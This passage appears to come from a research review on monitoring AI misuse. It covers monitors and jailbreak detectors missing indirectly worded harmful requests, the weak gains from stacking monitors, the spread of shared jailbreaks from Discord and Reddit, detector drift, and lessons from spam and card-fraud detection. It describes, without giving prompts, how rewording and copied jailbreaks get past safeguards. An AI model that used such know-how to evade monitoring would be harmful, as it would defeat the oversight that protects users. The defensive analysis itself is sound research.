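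In their study of cyber defenders, Campbell and colleagues found that keywords predicted refusals poorly, and they suggest this is because models learn a region of "harm-adjacent" meaning. A student's request for help defending a network may fall inside that region and an indirectly worded harmful request outside it, so adding words to a blocklist would fix neither error.

### Why a second monitor adds little

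Companies often use several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful requests will get past both.

Multiplying two monitors' miss rates underestimates how often both fail if they share a weakness for indirect wording. If half of the harmful requests are blunt and half indirect, WildGuard would miss 23.5% of them and Qwen3Guard 30.5%, at Karne's rates. Multiplying these rates predicts that both would miss 7%. But nearly all the missed requests are indirect, and WildGuard misses 46% of the indirect requests and Qwen3Guard 60%. Even if the two monitors' errors on indirect requests are unrelated, both would miss about 14% of all requests, twice the prediction.

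Stacking monitors also combines their false alarms. If a company flags a request whenever either of two monitors does, each needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false alarm rate at 1%. Under that limit, the best of the 21 possible pairs missed 163 of the 344 newly answered requests and a stack of all seven missed 184, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair, which missed 133.

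Among these 344 requests, the overlap in errors was modest. The best pair missed 163, compared with the 149 expected if their errors were unrelated, and several pairs showed no excess. The limit on false alarms probably did more than this overlap to make stacking ineffective here. Small differences are also weak evidence, because gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests between runs.

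Layered safeguards may be more effective if the layers work in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as commands they were about to run. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, nearly five times what they would have missed if their errors were unrelated. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, about what unrelated errors would give.

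Fixed rules are not a general remedy. They missed 53% of a set of actions from areas they didn't cover, even though nobody was trying to evade them. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Some of the overlap between judges also came from cases that were hard for any monitor, with estimates of that share ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

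### Reading the answer instead of the request

All of Karne's monitors used either the text of the request or Gemma's activations while it processed the request. A monitor that reads the answer has different evidence, because a harmful answer may be explicit even when the request was not.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models for *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any of the models. They scored monitors by average precision, on which random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of answers that were harmful. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.037 when it read only the prompt and 0.252 when it also read the answer. After training on examples from the same collection, it scored 0.885 with the answer.

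The last figure is probably too optimistic for a deployed chatbot, since the test prompts and models came from the same sources as the training examples. Some prompts were labelled malicious because they contained a prompt injection rather than a request for harmful content, which exaggerates the gap between prompts and answers. The study did not test deliberate rewording, but it does show that a monitor can be useless at predicting harmful answers from prompts and still become good at recognising those answers.

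Recall on answered requests depends on both the monitor and the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven models. A company that replaces its model therefore has to measure this recall again, even if it keeps the same monitor.

For agents, a monitor can judge the action instead of the words that led to it. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded users' instructions in six ways while keeping the agent's actions identical. After they subtracted the effect of a trivial change in spacing, no general-purpose guard changed more than 1.4% of its verdicts. Guards built for agents changed more, by 1.3% to 3.5% on average. This is encouraging, but the rewordings were not attempts to disguise a harmful aim, so the study tests whether wording changes a guard's verdict on a visible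 action, which is an easier problem than Karne's.

### Training on matched wordings

If a monitor has learned to rely on explicitness, new training examples might correct it. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested them on the other 197, resetting each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The simplest version was trained on only the original wordings, and others were trained on all three wordings.

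The table shows the results, including false alarms on two kinds of harmless request: those worded indirectly, and those containing words associated with harm, such as a programming question that uses the word "kill".

| Examples used for training | Recall on answered indirect requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, harm-related words | Recall on 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
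| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm-related words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When trained only on three wordings of the harmful requests, the guard caught nearly every harmful request but also learned to flag harmless ones for being indirect. Adding three wordings of harmless requests removed most of those false alarms. For the last version, Karne also penalised the guard for changing its original scores for harmless text. This halved the false alarms on harm-related words, but they were still twelve times as common as before training.

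Because Karne reset every threshold, the retrained guards flag about as much ordinary harmless traffic as the original. The added false alarms affect particular people, such as programmers, security students and novelists, whose harmless requests use alarming words. This problem was worse for Llama Guard 3. Training on matched wordings raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 91%, but also raised its false alarm rate on harm-related words from 1.6% to 29.6%. The extra steps reduced that rate to 13.3%.

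Karne tried a common remedy for false alarms, which is to add safe prompts that resemble harmful ones to the guard's training data. The 1,350 added prompts came from a benchmark for over-refusal. When the harmful training examples were in their original wording only, recall on indirect requests that the model answered fell to 3.5%. Most of the added prompts were indirect and all were labeled "safe", so the guard learned to discount indirect wording. A company that retrains its monitor on users' complaints about false alarms could make the same mistake. Its flag count would then fall, which would look like the intended improvement.

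The 89% recall is probably higher than a company would get from real users, because the same AI model wrote the training and test versions. The other test sets better show how the guard handles unfamiliar wording. On those that use persuasion, matched training raised recall from 8% to 36%, so the guard still missed almost two thirds. Nobody in the experiment could react to the new guard. When a company deploys such a guard, its flag rate will probably jump even if its users behave exactly as before.

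### Flags triggered by refusals

Some monitors read the whole conversation, including the model's replies, which ties the flag count to the refusal count in another way. For their misuse-monitoring benchmark, Pramod and colleagues took 548 transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a harmful task in steps. They cut each transcript just before the agent's first harmful act and added a message in which the agent refused to continue.

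One type of monitor read the full conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks so far. On nine of the ten models used to run it, it gave the refusal an average suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. It also flagged 82% to 99% of the refused conversations on nine models. When a refusal explains why a task looks like fraud, the monitor apparently takes that as confirmation that the user intended fraud.

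The model's own refusals may therefore account for many of the flagged messages. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, 94% of refusals scored above the threshold. If the target model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, the refusals alone would produce about 893 flags. If users then reword their requests and the model refuses only 500, those flags fall to 470, even if the monitor recognises the reworded requests just as well as the plain ones. The refusal count and the flag count fall together, and an analyst might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation that misuse had declined.

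A count of flagged conversations is less affected. With the same monitor, 88% of the refused conversations already had a flag before the refusal, and only about 8% got their first flag from the refusal.

Monitors that judged only the agent's actions mostly gave refusals the lowest score and almost never flagged them. But on most models they flagged 28% to 48% of the refused conversations for something earlier in the transcript, such as preparation for the harmful step. These flags may point to real attempts at misuse, but they take reviewers' time without preventing a harmful answer, because the agent was about to refuse. A company can separate the two effects by recording which message triggered each flag and whether the model went on to comply.

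## How evasive wording spreads and detectors go out of date

A wording that gets past both the model and the monitor distorts the statistics far more once other people copy it. One person gets refused while searching for it, and everyone else starts with text that works. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the WildChat logs, reports that many of the jailbreaks in them are exact copies of texts from the internet. One text was sent 3,903 times by 211 users, and another 1,684 times by 294 users.

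If each of those 211 people had searched alone and found a wording that worked on the fourth try, as in the earlier example of 100 learners, they would have added 633 refusals to the log. If one person found the wording and the other 210 copied it, they added three. A company that relies on a burst of refusals to detect that users are learning would notice nothing in the second case.

### From one inventor to many users

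The fullest public record of how jailbreaks spread covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active account produced 36 in 250 days.

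Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar texts. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine versions, and these typically lasted 42 days and involved two accounts. The larger families lasted 208 days on average and involved 24 accounts, probably because people copy and vary the texts that work and forget the rest. Commenters often discussed whether a text worked, and visitors to one website, JailbreakChat, voted on it. A few people therefore did the testing for everyone else, and a company whose model they tested would have had trouble telling their failed attempts from ordinary refused requests.

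Jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it in public, where companies might find it. A company that relied on public forums for warning would have learned of that family almost five months after it appeared on Discord.

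The spread of jailbreaks has since become harder for the public to see. Discord was the first known source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks in *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that tracks them across online communities. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned its main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks in December 2025. The ban may have slowed the spread of jailbreaks, but it also removed a place where outsiders could watch them spread.

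If users only copied jailbreaks, a company could easily block the texts it had already seen. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues retested worked less than a tenth of the time. However, small changes in wording restored much of the success of the best ones. Updates may also prompt people to experiment. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* reports that model updates set off new exploration among WildChat users, though in ordinary use rather than evasion.

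### A detector left alone for nine months

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month's data, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

If people sent 1,000 jailbreaks a month, the number the detector missed would rise from 2 to 55, while the number it flagged would fall only from 998 to 945. A 5% fall in flags is easy to overlook, and an analyst who noticed it could mistake it for a slight decline in misuse.

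Only part of this series records what people actually did. Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks, ten for each day, from 76 usable texts they found in archived copies of JailbreakChat. About half the draws favoured texts with the most votes overall, to imitate novices who pick something well known, and the rest favoured texts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trends. The remaining 900 jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet and colleagues relabelled because many of its labels were unsuitable for training a detector. People usually share a jailbreak with a blank for the harmful request, so Piet and colleagues filled in nearly all the blanks themselves.

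The simulation may make the traffic change more slowly than it really did. Votes accumulate, so a text that was popular in spring can keep appearing in autumn even if it has stopped working. Each of the 76 texts appears about 39 times on average, which gives a detector many chances to recognise it. But Piet and colleagues also let each text enter the series only on the day its votes peaked, which makes its arrival more sudden than it would have been in reality.

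A more important limitation is that Piet and colleagues assumed attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. In performative prediction terms, the traffic in their experiment did not depend on the detector they deployed. People on JailbreakChat were reacting to ChatGPT's refusals, and the detector became outdated only as a side effect. If the detector itself had blocked users, they would have had a reason to look for wordings it missed, and its false negative rate would probably have risen faster.

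The experiment also covers only single messages and only general-purpose jailbreaks, which are texts that people can combine with almost any harmful request. Softly worded requests like those in Karne's experiment contain no such text, so the 5.5% doesn't include them.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

A company could keep its detector current by having people label new traffic every week, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called self-training. Each week, the current detector labels all the new requests. The company treats these labels as correct, adds the requests to the training data and trains the next week's detector on all the data so far. People label only the data from the initial period.

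| Human-labelled start | Retraining | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| One month | Weekly, correct labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly, correct labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly, own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 0.3% | 4.4% |

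After a month of human labels, retraining the detector on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones. A detector can learn from its own labels if the traffic changes slowly. Suppose a detector recognises any wording within one step of something in its training data, and users' wording moves half a step a week. A fixed detector stops recognising their wording after two weeks. A detector that retrains every week recognises this week's wording, adds it to the training data and can then recognise next week's.

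If users move three steps at once, the same process makes detection worse. The detector labels the new wording harmless, and the next version learns from that label to let the wording through.

The lower half of the table shows how much self-training depends on the initial human labels. With only one week of them, monthly self-training was barely better than not retraining. Other shortcuts made the detector worse. When Piet and colleagues retrained only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% it missed without retraining. A version that took less computation, in which they retrained only the last stage of the model, went from missing 3.6% to missing 4.4%.

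Self-training also removes evidence of its own failures. Suppose a detector catches 998 of 1,000 familiar jailbreaks but only 20 of 200 new ones. Its true recall is about 85%. If the company calculates recall from the detector's own labels, every jailbreak it missed counts as harmless, so the calculated recall is always 100%. A second method that makes different mistakes can expose some of the misses.

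### Recognising an attack by its effect

Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak absent from their data. Of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

They also tested a second method, active monitoring, which relies on a text's effect on a model instead of its wording. It takes answers that a moderation classifier marks as harmful and checks whether the text around the request also makes a test model answer other requests that it normally declines. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two sets. On the main dataset, it was less accurate than the self-trained detector. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts.

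Active monitoring is useful for measurement because it can find jailbreaks that a detector misses. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of these. A sudden increase in jailbreaks that active monitoring catches and the ordinary detector misses would suggest that a new kind of wording is in circulation.

Its first step can also miss harmful answers, because it ignores any answer that the moderation classifier labels harmless. An answer that gives dangerous instructions in neutral language may never reach the second step. The method cannot confirm a jailbreak that works for only one request.

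### The case against an arms race

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian argue in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that attacks have not become steadily more sophisticated, although the evidence above suggests an arms race in which users invent new wordings and companies respond. They had far more data than Piet and colleagues, and their data came from real conversations.

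One study combined 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two public hacking events. For a sample of about 104,000, it calculated measures of complexity such as length, vocabulary range, readability, how much the text can be compressed and how well a language model can predict it. In 33 of 36 comparisons between successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones and normal conversations, the difference was negligible. The largest difference was in length, but a random successful jailbreak would still be longer than a random normal conversation only about 60% of the time.

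Toxic answers fell in June 2023 and stayed lower, apart from a small rise in the final month, while users' messages did not become noticeably more complex or toxic. Creo and colleagues attribute both the fall and the rise to updates of the underlying models. They conclude that ordinary people's jailbreaks have reached a practical limit while defences have continued to improve.

The best evidence in their favour is that this fall lasted. If WildChat users had quickly learned to get around the updated models, toxic answers should have risen again within weeks. The finding also fits Hicke and Tomlinson's result that, in ordinary use, individual users change their habits very little.

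Toxicity is a poor proxy for harm, since a polite guide to fraud doesn't count as toxic. Creo and colleagues classed a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5 for toxicity, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did, and as normal otherwise. Under this definition, a conversation in which a user swears at the chatbot and gets an insult back would count as a successful jailbreak.

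The definition also makes the comparison partly circular. It puts harmful requests disguised as ordinary conversation in the normal group, so the most successful disguises cannot affect the complexity of the jailbreak group.

The gap between toxicity and harm can be very wide. When Shen and colleagues scored answers to the oldest and most widely shared family of jailbreaks, only 0.01% were toxic by the same cutoff of 0.5. Yet across all the jailbreaks they tested, GPT-3.5 answered 69% of forbidden questions on average. (Some of these questions, such as requests for legal opinions, were fairly mild.)

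Toxicity scores also vary with the classifier. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from several chatbots, 3.0% of the conversations had a toxic answer by one method and 5.8% by another. Creo and colleagues used one classifier for most of their collections and a different one for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which adds noise to comparisons between LMSYS-Chat-1M and the others.

Suppose we apply their measure to the earlier example of two weeks of traffic, and only plainly worded messages and the answers to them are toxic. Between the two weeks, toxic answers fall from 50 to 24 while harmful answers rise from 50 to 384, so toxicity in the answers can fall even when harm increases greatly. However, toxic *requests* also fall in the example, from 1,000 to 480, and Creo and colleagues found no such fall. Their result is therefore evidence against a mass switch from blunt to polite wording in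 WildChat, unless newcomers who asked bluntly kept replacing the people who had learned to ask politely.

That exception matters because the entire time trend comes from WildChat; the other collections have no dates or cover only short periods. WildChat was also changing in other ways. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the share of its conversations devoted to generating text rose from 23% to 55% between its start in 2023 and August 2024, so a flat average could combine opposite trends among different users. WildChat also may not represent other services well. OpenAI found that, for versions of GPT-5, rates of undesirable behaviour estimated from WildChat differed from the rates in its own traffic by a factor of about three on average.

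Even a perfect measure of complexity would not show whether monitors are falling behind, because a detector fails when a wording is unlike its training data, and a simple wording can be as unfamiliar as an elaborate one. Karne's indirect requests, for example, got past monitors without any complicated trick. The average user's sophistication is also little guide to the skill of the people who invent jailbreaks, since pasting one in takes no skill.

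Shen and colleagues, who studied the shared texts themselves, did find that jailbreaks became longer over 2023, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released major updates. The jailbreaks were on average one and a half times as long as other shared prompts. These findings don't contradict those of Creo and colleagues, who compared conversations and counted any toxic message as an attempt, whether or not it contained a jailbreak.

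Creo and colleagues call the situation a fragile equilibrium because experts could develop more sophisticated attacks for others to copy. Tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggest that developing such attacks has become harder but is still possible. Its experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took them 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

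An increase of that size would deter many people from searching, but copying spreads the effort across everyone who uses the result. If an expert needs 40 hours instead of one and 1,000 people use the result, the extra effort is just over two minutes per person. Sharing a text that widely also gives the company a better chance of finding and blocking it, so the people with the most to gain may keep it to themselves. PrompTrend's tests suggest that most shared texts no longer work well. Those first seen on Discord succeeded 3.9% of the time against Claude models and 1.6% against OpenAI's. Even so, voting and discussion can direct people to the few that work.

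### A guardrail in production in 2026

JailbreaksOverTime and the time trend from Creo and colleagues describe the early years of chatbots, and newer dated series are scarce. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still relies on Piet and colleagues for evidence that detectors deteriorate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a warning system by inserting jailbreaks into a stream of requests at a chosen moment, and notes that this is not a natural change over time.

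The best recent evidence comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor, which sells a guardrail, a classifier that screens requests and answers for its customers' AI systems. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sangfor put a new version into service on 30 March 2026, and by June 15 new kinds of threat had required updates. An automated retraining system handled 14 of them, and staff took over the remaining one after the system had failed twice.

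The study follows six of the 15 in detail. Three were new ways of disguising familiar requests and three were harmful topics that the guardrail had never learned. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier.

| New threat, in order of training | Original guardrail | Version just before training on this threat | Version just after |
|---|---|---|---|
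| First disguise | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Territorial misinformation | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Second disguise | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Third disguise | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Training on earlier threats helped only a little with later ones. Before the last round, the guardrail had learned five new threats, but its score on the sixth had risen only from 58 to 69. Each threat still needed its own examples. A detector that learns only from its own labels would do badly here, because it can't correctly label something it doesn't recognise.

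An outdated detector can flag too much as well as too little. Sangfor's original guardrail caught 43% of the harmful gambling requests. It caught 97% of the harmful requests in the second disguise, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless requests written in the same style. After retraining, it flagged 1.7% of the harmless requests in that test and still caught 98% of the harmful ones. If that style had become popular with ordinary users, flags would have risen sharply without any increase in misuse, then fallen sharply after retraining.

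Ming and colleagues cut the time needed to update the guardrail from 40–90 hours to 16–24, including about two hours of human work. Unlike Piet and colleagues, they require a person to confirm each new threat before retraining starts. They keep this step because it makes the guardrail harder to corrupt with misleading traffic.

The count of 15 threats measures how often the guardrail needed repair, not how many users were evading it. Sangfor's staff also look for new techniques in research papers, security forums and their own tests. Some of the gaps were topics that nobody had trained the guardrail to cover, and a new topic can expose a gap even if no user has changed how they ask. The study does not report each threat's share of the traffic, so it can't show whether harmful answers rose or fell between updates.

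The count also depends on somebody noticing the topics a detector doesn't cover. Sangfor learned of these mainly from its customers, such as a bank that found requests for help with gambling in its own traffic. A rival system that retrains only when requests look unusual never adapted to either kind of misinformation, because those requests looked like ordinary text.

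## What spam filtering and payment fraud detection learned

Sangfor learned about some of its guardrail's gaps from customers. Email providers and payment companies have relied on such reports for decades. Spammers and fraudsters also adapt to get past detectors, but their victims often notice and complain, and those complaints can reveal some of what the detectors missed.

### A filter that expects the edit

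In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. They pointed out that the usual methods for handling drifting data did not solve the problem, because those methods allowed for changes over time but not for changes in response to the filter.

Their basic filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email, and flags an email if its total score is above a cutoff. The spammer knows the scores and looks for the edits that bring the total down to the cutoff while reducing the spam's value to the spammer the least. Suppose an email is 6 points over, and each added innocent word, such as "syllabus", lowers the total by 2 points and the spam's value by 1. The spammer then adds three such words. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 to the spammer, so adding up to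 about 20 words was worthwhile. If an email needed more, the spammer sent it unchanged.

A filter can prepare for this by working backwards from each email that arrives. It identifies the spam messages that would have turned into that email after the easiest edits, and adds up their probabilities. This makes an email suspicious if it scores just under the cutoff and contains several of the most innocent-looking words.

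Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. The table shows the results for the lowest of the three penalties they set for flagging a legitimate message.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects edits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
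| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter caught no spam. It wrongly flagged two legitimate emails, the same number as before, so its total flags fell from 389 to 2 while the amount of spam stayed the same.

The filter designed to predict edits flagged no legitimate emails when the spammer added words. If an email looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, it is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it. The spammer's reaction therefore gives the filter some useful information, provided the filter predicts that reaction correctly.

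That condition is hard to meet. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and benefits, and that the spammer chose the best edits for beating the ordinary filter, without realising that the new one accounted for them. They left cases where spammers know less or edit badly for later work.

They also let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer relearning the filter each time. When the spammer could only add words, the two sides never settled. The added words stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, then went back to them once they looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, although the underlying spam was the same in every round. Someone monitoring a real filter in such a cycle could easily mistake each upswing for a lasting improvement.

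### Twelve years of spam, six versions of a filter

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran each of 2.2 million real spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six versions of SpamAssassin, a free filter, released between 2002 and 2009. Each version contains hundreds of rules that look for particular tricks, such as a misspelt "Viagra". The messages came from spam traps, addresses set up only to attract spam, so the collection did not depend on what any filter had caught.

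For five of the six versions, the rules introduced in that version matched less and less spam after its release. The exception was the newest, which spammers had had little time to react to. The January 2007 version was the best match for over 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007. ("Best match" means that more of its rules fired than those of any other version.)

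Some tricks nearly disappeared once a rule could detect them, while others became more common.

| Feature of the message | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in digits | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a temporary internet address | 1% | 7% |

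A spammer can stop writing in capitals without losing anything. Spammers may have kept using temporary internet addresses because they were sending from hijacked home computers and could not easily replace them.

The drop after each release does not prove that spammers were reacting to the filter. Developers write rules to match recent spam, so the rules will match less over time if spam changes for any reason. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, gives the example of spam advertising "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards, which was heavy in April 2003. The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive words remained useful for detecting spam. In an earlier analysis of 2,500 messages, cited by Calais Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan even concluded that spam changes slowly. However, a reaction to the filter would explain better than a passing fashion why the share of spam that the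 2007 version matched best fell by more than half in the year of its release.

Many spammers did not adapt. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted the messages into four groups according to which versions of the filter caught them. In the most recent data, almost half of the spam was in a group that the two newest versions caught about 99% of the time, and about a fifth was in a group that every version caught fairly often. Some senders may have been using old bulk-mail software or believed their tricks still worked.

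This persistence can also hide what the others are doing. One group, which only the 2009 version could detect, made up less than 10% of spam each year until 2007, then began to grow. An email provider still using the 2007 version would have kept flagging large amounts of familiar spam while the new kind spread.

### Acting quickly and hiding the response

Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, describe how Facebook defended itself against spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away their passwords). They divide the contest into a repeating cycle of four phases:

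- **Attack:** nobody at the company has noticed the campaign.
- **Detect:** the company has noticed it and is preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker has not yet realised.
- **Mutate:** the attacker has realised and is looking for a way round it.

Facebook tries to make the first two phases short and the last two long. It lengthened the defence phase by hiding its response. An account suspected of phishing could still see the messages it had sent, but nobody else could. It lengthened the mutation phase by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change. When Facebook began filtering phishing messages by their text, attackers inserted punctuation and images. When it also began using the attackers' internet addresses, they had to route their traffic through networks of hijacked computers.

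Hiding the response also protects the statistics. As long as attackers believe their messages are arriving, they have no reason to reword them, so the number the company catches still tracks the number they send.

Delaying the response can also hide a rule, because an offender who is banned a week after the offence can't easily tell which action caused the ban. But Stein and colleagues wanted Facebook's response to be both hidden and fast, because attacks on a social network grow quickly. In one phishing attack they graphed, the attacker used each stolen account to steal more, and the system detected the attack only in the eighth hour. They would rather have a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000, because that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. Delay makes more sense if each offence does little damage and offenders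 learn a lot from each response.

A defence can also be too strict. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) discusses attackers who learn so much about a classifier's training data that they can imitate harmless traffic perfectly. Retraining on the same features then no longer helps, because those features don't distinguish the attacks from ordinary use. Sethi and Kantardzic would accept slightly easier evasion if the defender could still detect the attacks and recover.

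### Complaints about missed spam

People can report spam that reaches their inbox. In a post to Gmail users, Google (2007) said that when a spammer got past the filter, a wave of reports showed up on its charts almost immediately. Engineers could usually fix the problem within hours, though it sometimes took days or weeks.

These reports are useful because they identify spam that the filter missed. Suppose spammers send 10,000 messages a day, and recipients report 2% of those that reach an inbox. The amount of spam the filter catches could fall by a third for either of two reasons.

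| | Spam sent | Recall | Caught | Delivered | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Less spam | 6,667 | 90% | 6,000 | 667 | 13 |
| Spammers evade the filter | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 80 |

The filter correctly flags 6,000 messages in either case, so the provider can't tell from that count alone whether spam has become less common or the filter is catching a smaller share of it. It can tell from user reports, which fall if there is less spam and quadruple if spammers have learned to evade the filter. If the provider knows that people report 2% of delivered spam, it can also calculate recall. Eighty reports imply 4,000 missed messages, so the filter caught 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%.

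People can also report the opposite error by marking a message in the spam folder as legitimate, so the provider has an outside signal for false positives as well as false negatives. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system that uses both kinds of report to decide whom to believe. It groups nearly identical emails, adds up the trust scores of the people who reported them, and blocks the group once the total is high enough. Users gain trust by agreeing with other reliable reporters and lose it by wrongly marking spam as legitimate.

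Spam filters needed to weight reports by how trustworthy the reporter was because spammers can open accounts and file false reports. Ordinary complaint counts are also slow, since a campaign reaches many people before enough of them complain. Relying on a few trustworthy early reporters reduces that delay.

Complaints can also mislead, because people rarely complain about messages they never saw. Google tells companies that send bulk email how often recipients mark their messages as spam. The help page *Postmaster Tools dashboards* warns that this rate can drop suddenly from a high level to zero because Gmail has started sending the messages straight to the spam folder. A sender who looked only at the complaint rate might think recipients had begun to like the emails, so the rate is informative only alongside a count of the messages the filter diverted.

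The share of people who report spam can also change. If it doubled in the example, reports would double with no change in spam. Google wrote its 2007 post partly to ask users to keep reporting.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Complaints about card fraud are more formal. A cardholder who finds an unfamiliar charge can dispute it with the bank, which may reverse the payment, a step called a chargeback. Chargebacks come from outside the detector, but they are an imperfect record of fraud because some people overlook small charges and others dispute purchases they really made.

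Chargebacks take time to arrive, so recent fraud always looks rarer than it is. Suppose 1,000 frauds happen every month, and cardholders dispute 40% by the end of that month, 80% by the end of the next and all of them a month later. At the end of March, the company has recorded 1,000 frauds for January, 800 for February and 400 for March. Fraud seems to have fallen by 60% when it hasn't changed. To avoid this error, the company has to compare counts taken equally long after each month ends. At the end of February, it had recorded 400 frauds for February, the same number it recorded for March at the end of March.

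Investigators label a small share of payments sooner. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015), a classifier flags the riskiest payments, and investigators have time to check only some of them. Labels for nearly all other payments come several days later, after customers have had a chance to report fraud.

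A company that learned about fraud only from its investigators' findings would be using a biased sample. Suppose investigators check 100 alerts and find 40 frauds, while 100,000 other payments contain another 160 that nobody checks. Fraud makes up 40% of the investigated payments but only 0.2% of all payments. The missed frauds also differ from the ones investigators found, because the current classifier rated them as safe. Training on more investigated alerts would teach the next classifier little about them.

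Dal Pozzolo and colleagues got the best results by training one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed labels, then combining the two. This probably worked because the investigators' findings are recent but cover only transactions the system has already flagged, while the delayed labels cover nearly everything but are out of date. If a company pools them, the more numerous old labels can outweigh the new ones. In later work on the same problem, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million real card transactions from a three-year period to show the effects of rare fraud and changing behaviour.

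For someone monitoring AI, reviewed flags are like the investigated alerts. They arrive quickly and are fairly reliable, but the monitor has chosen them.

### Payments that never happened

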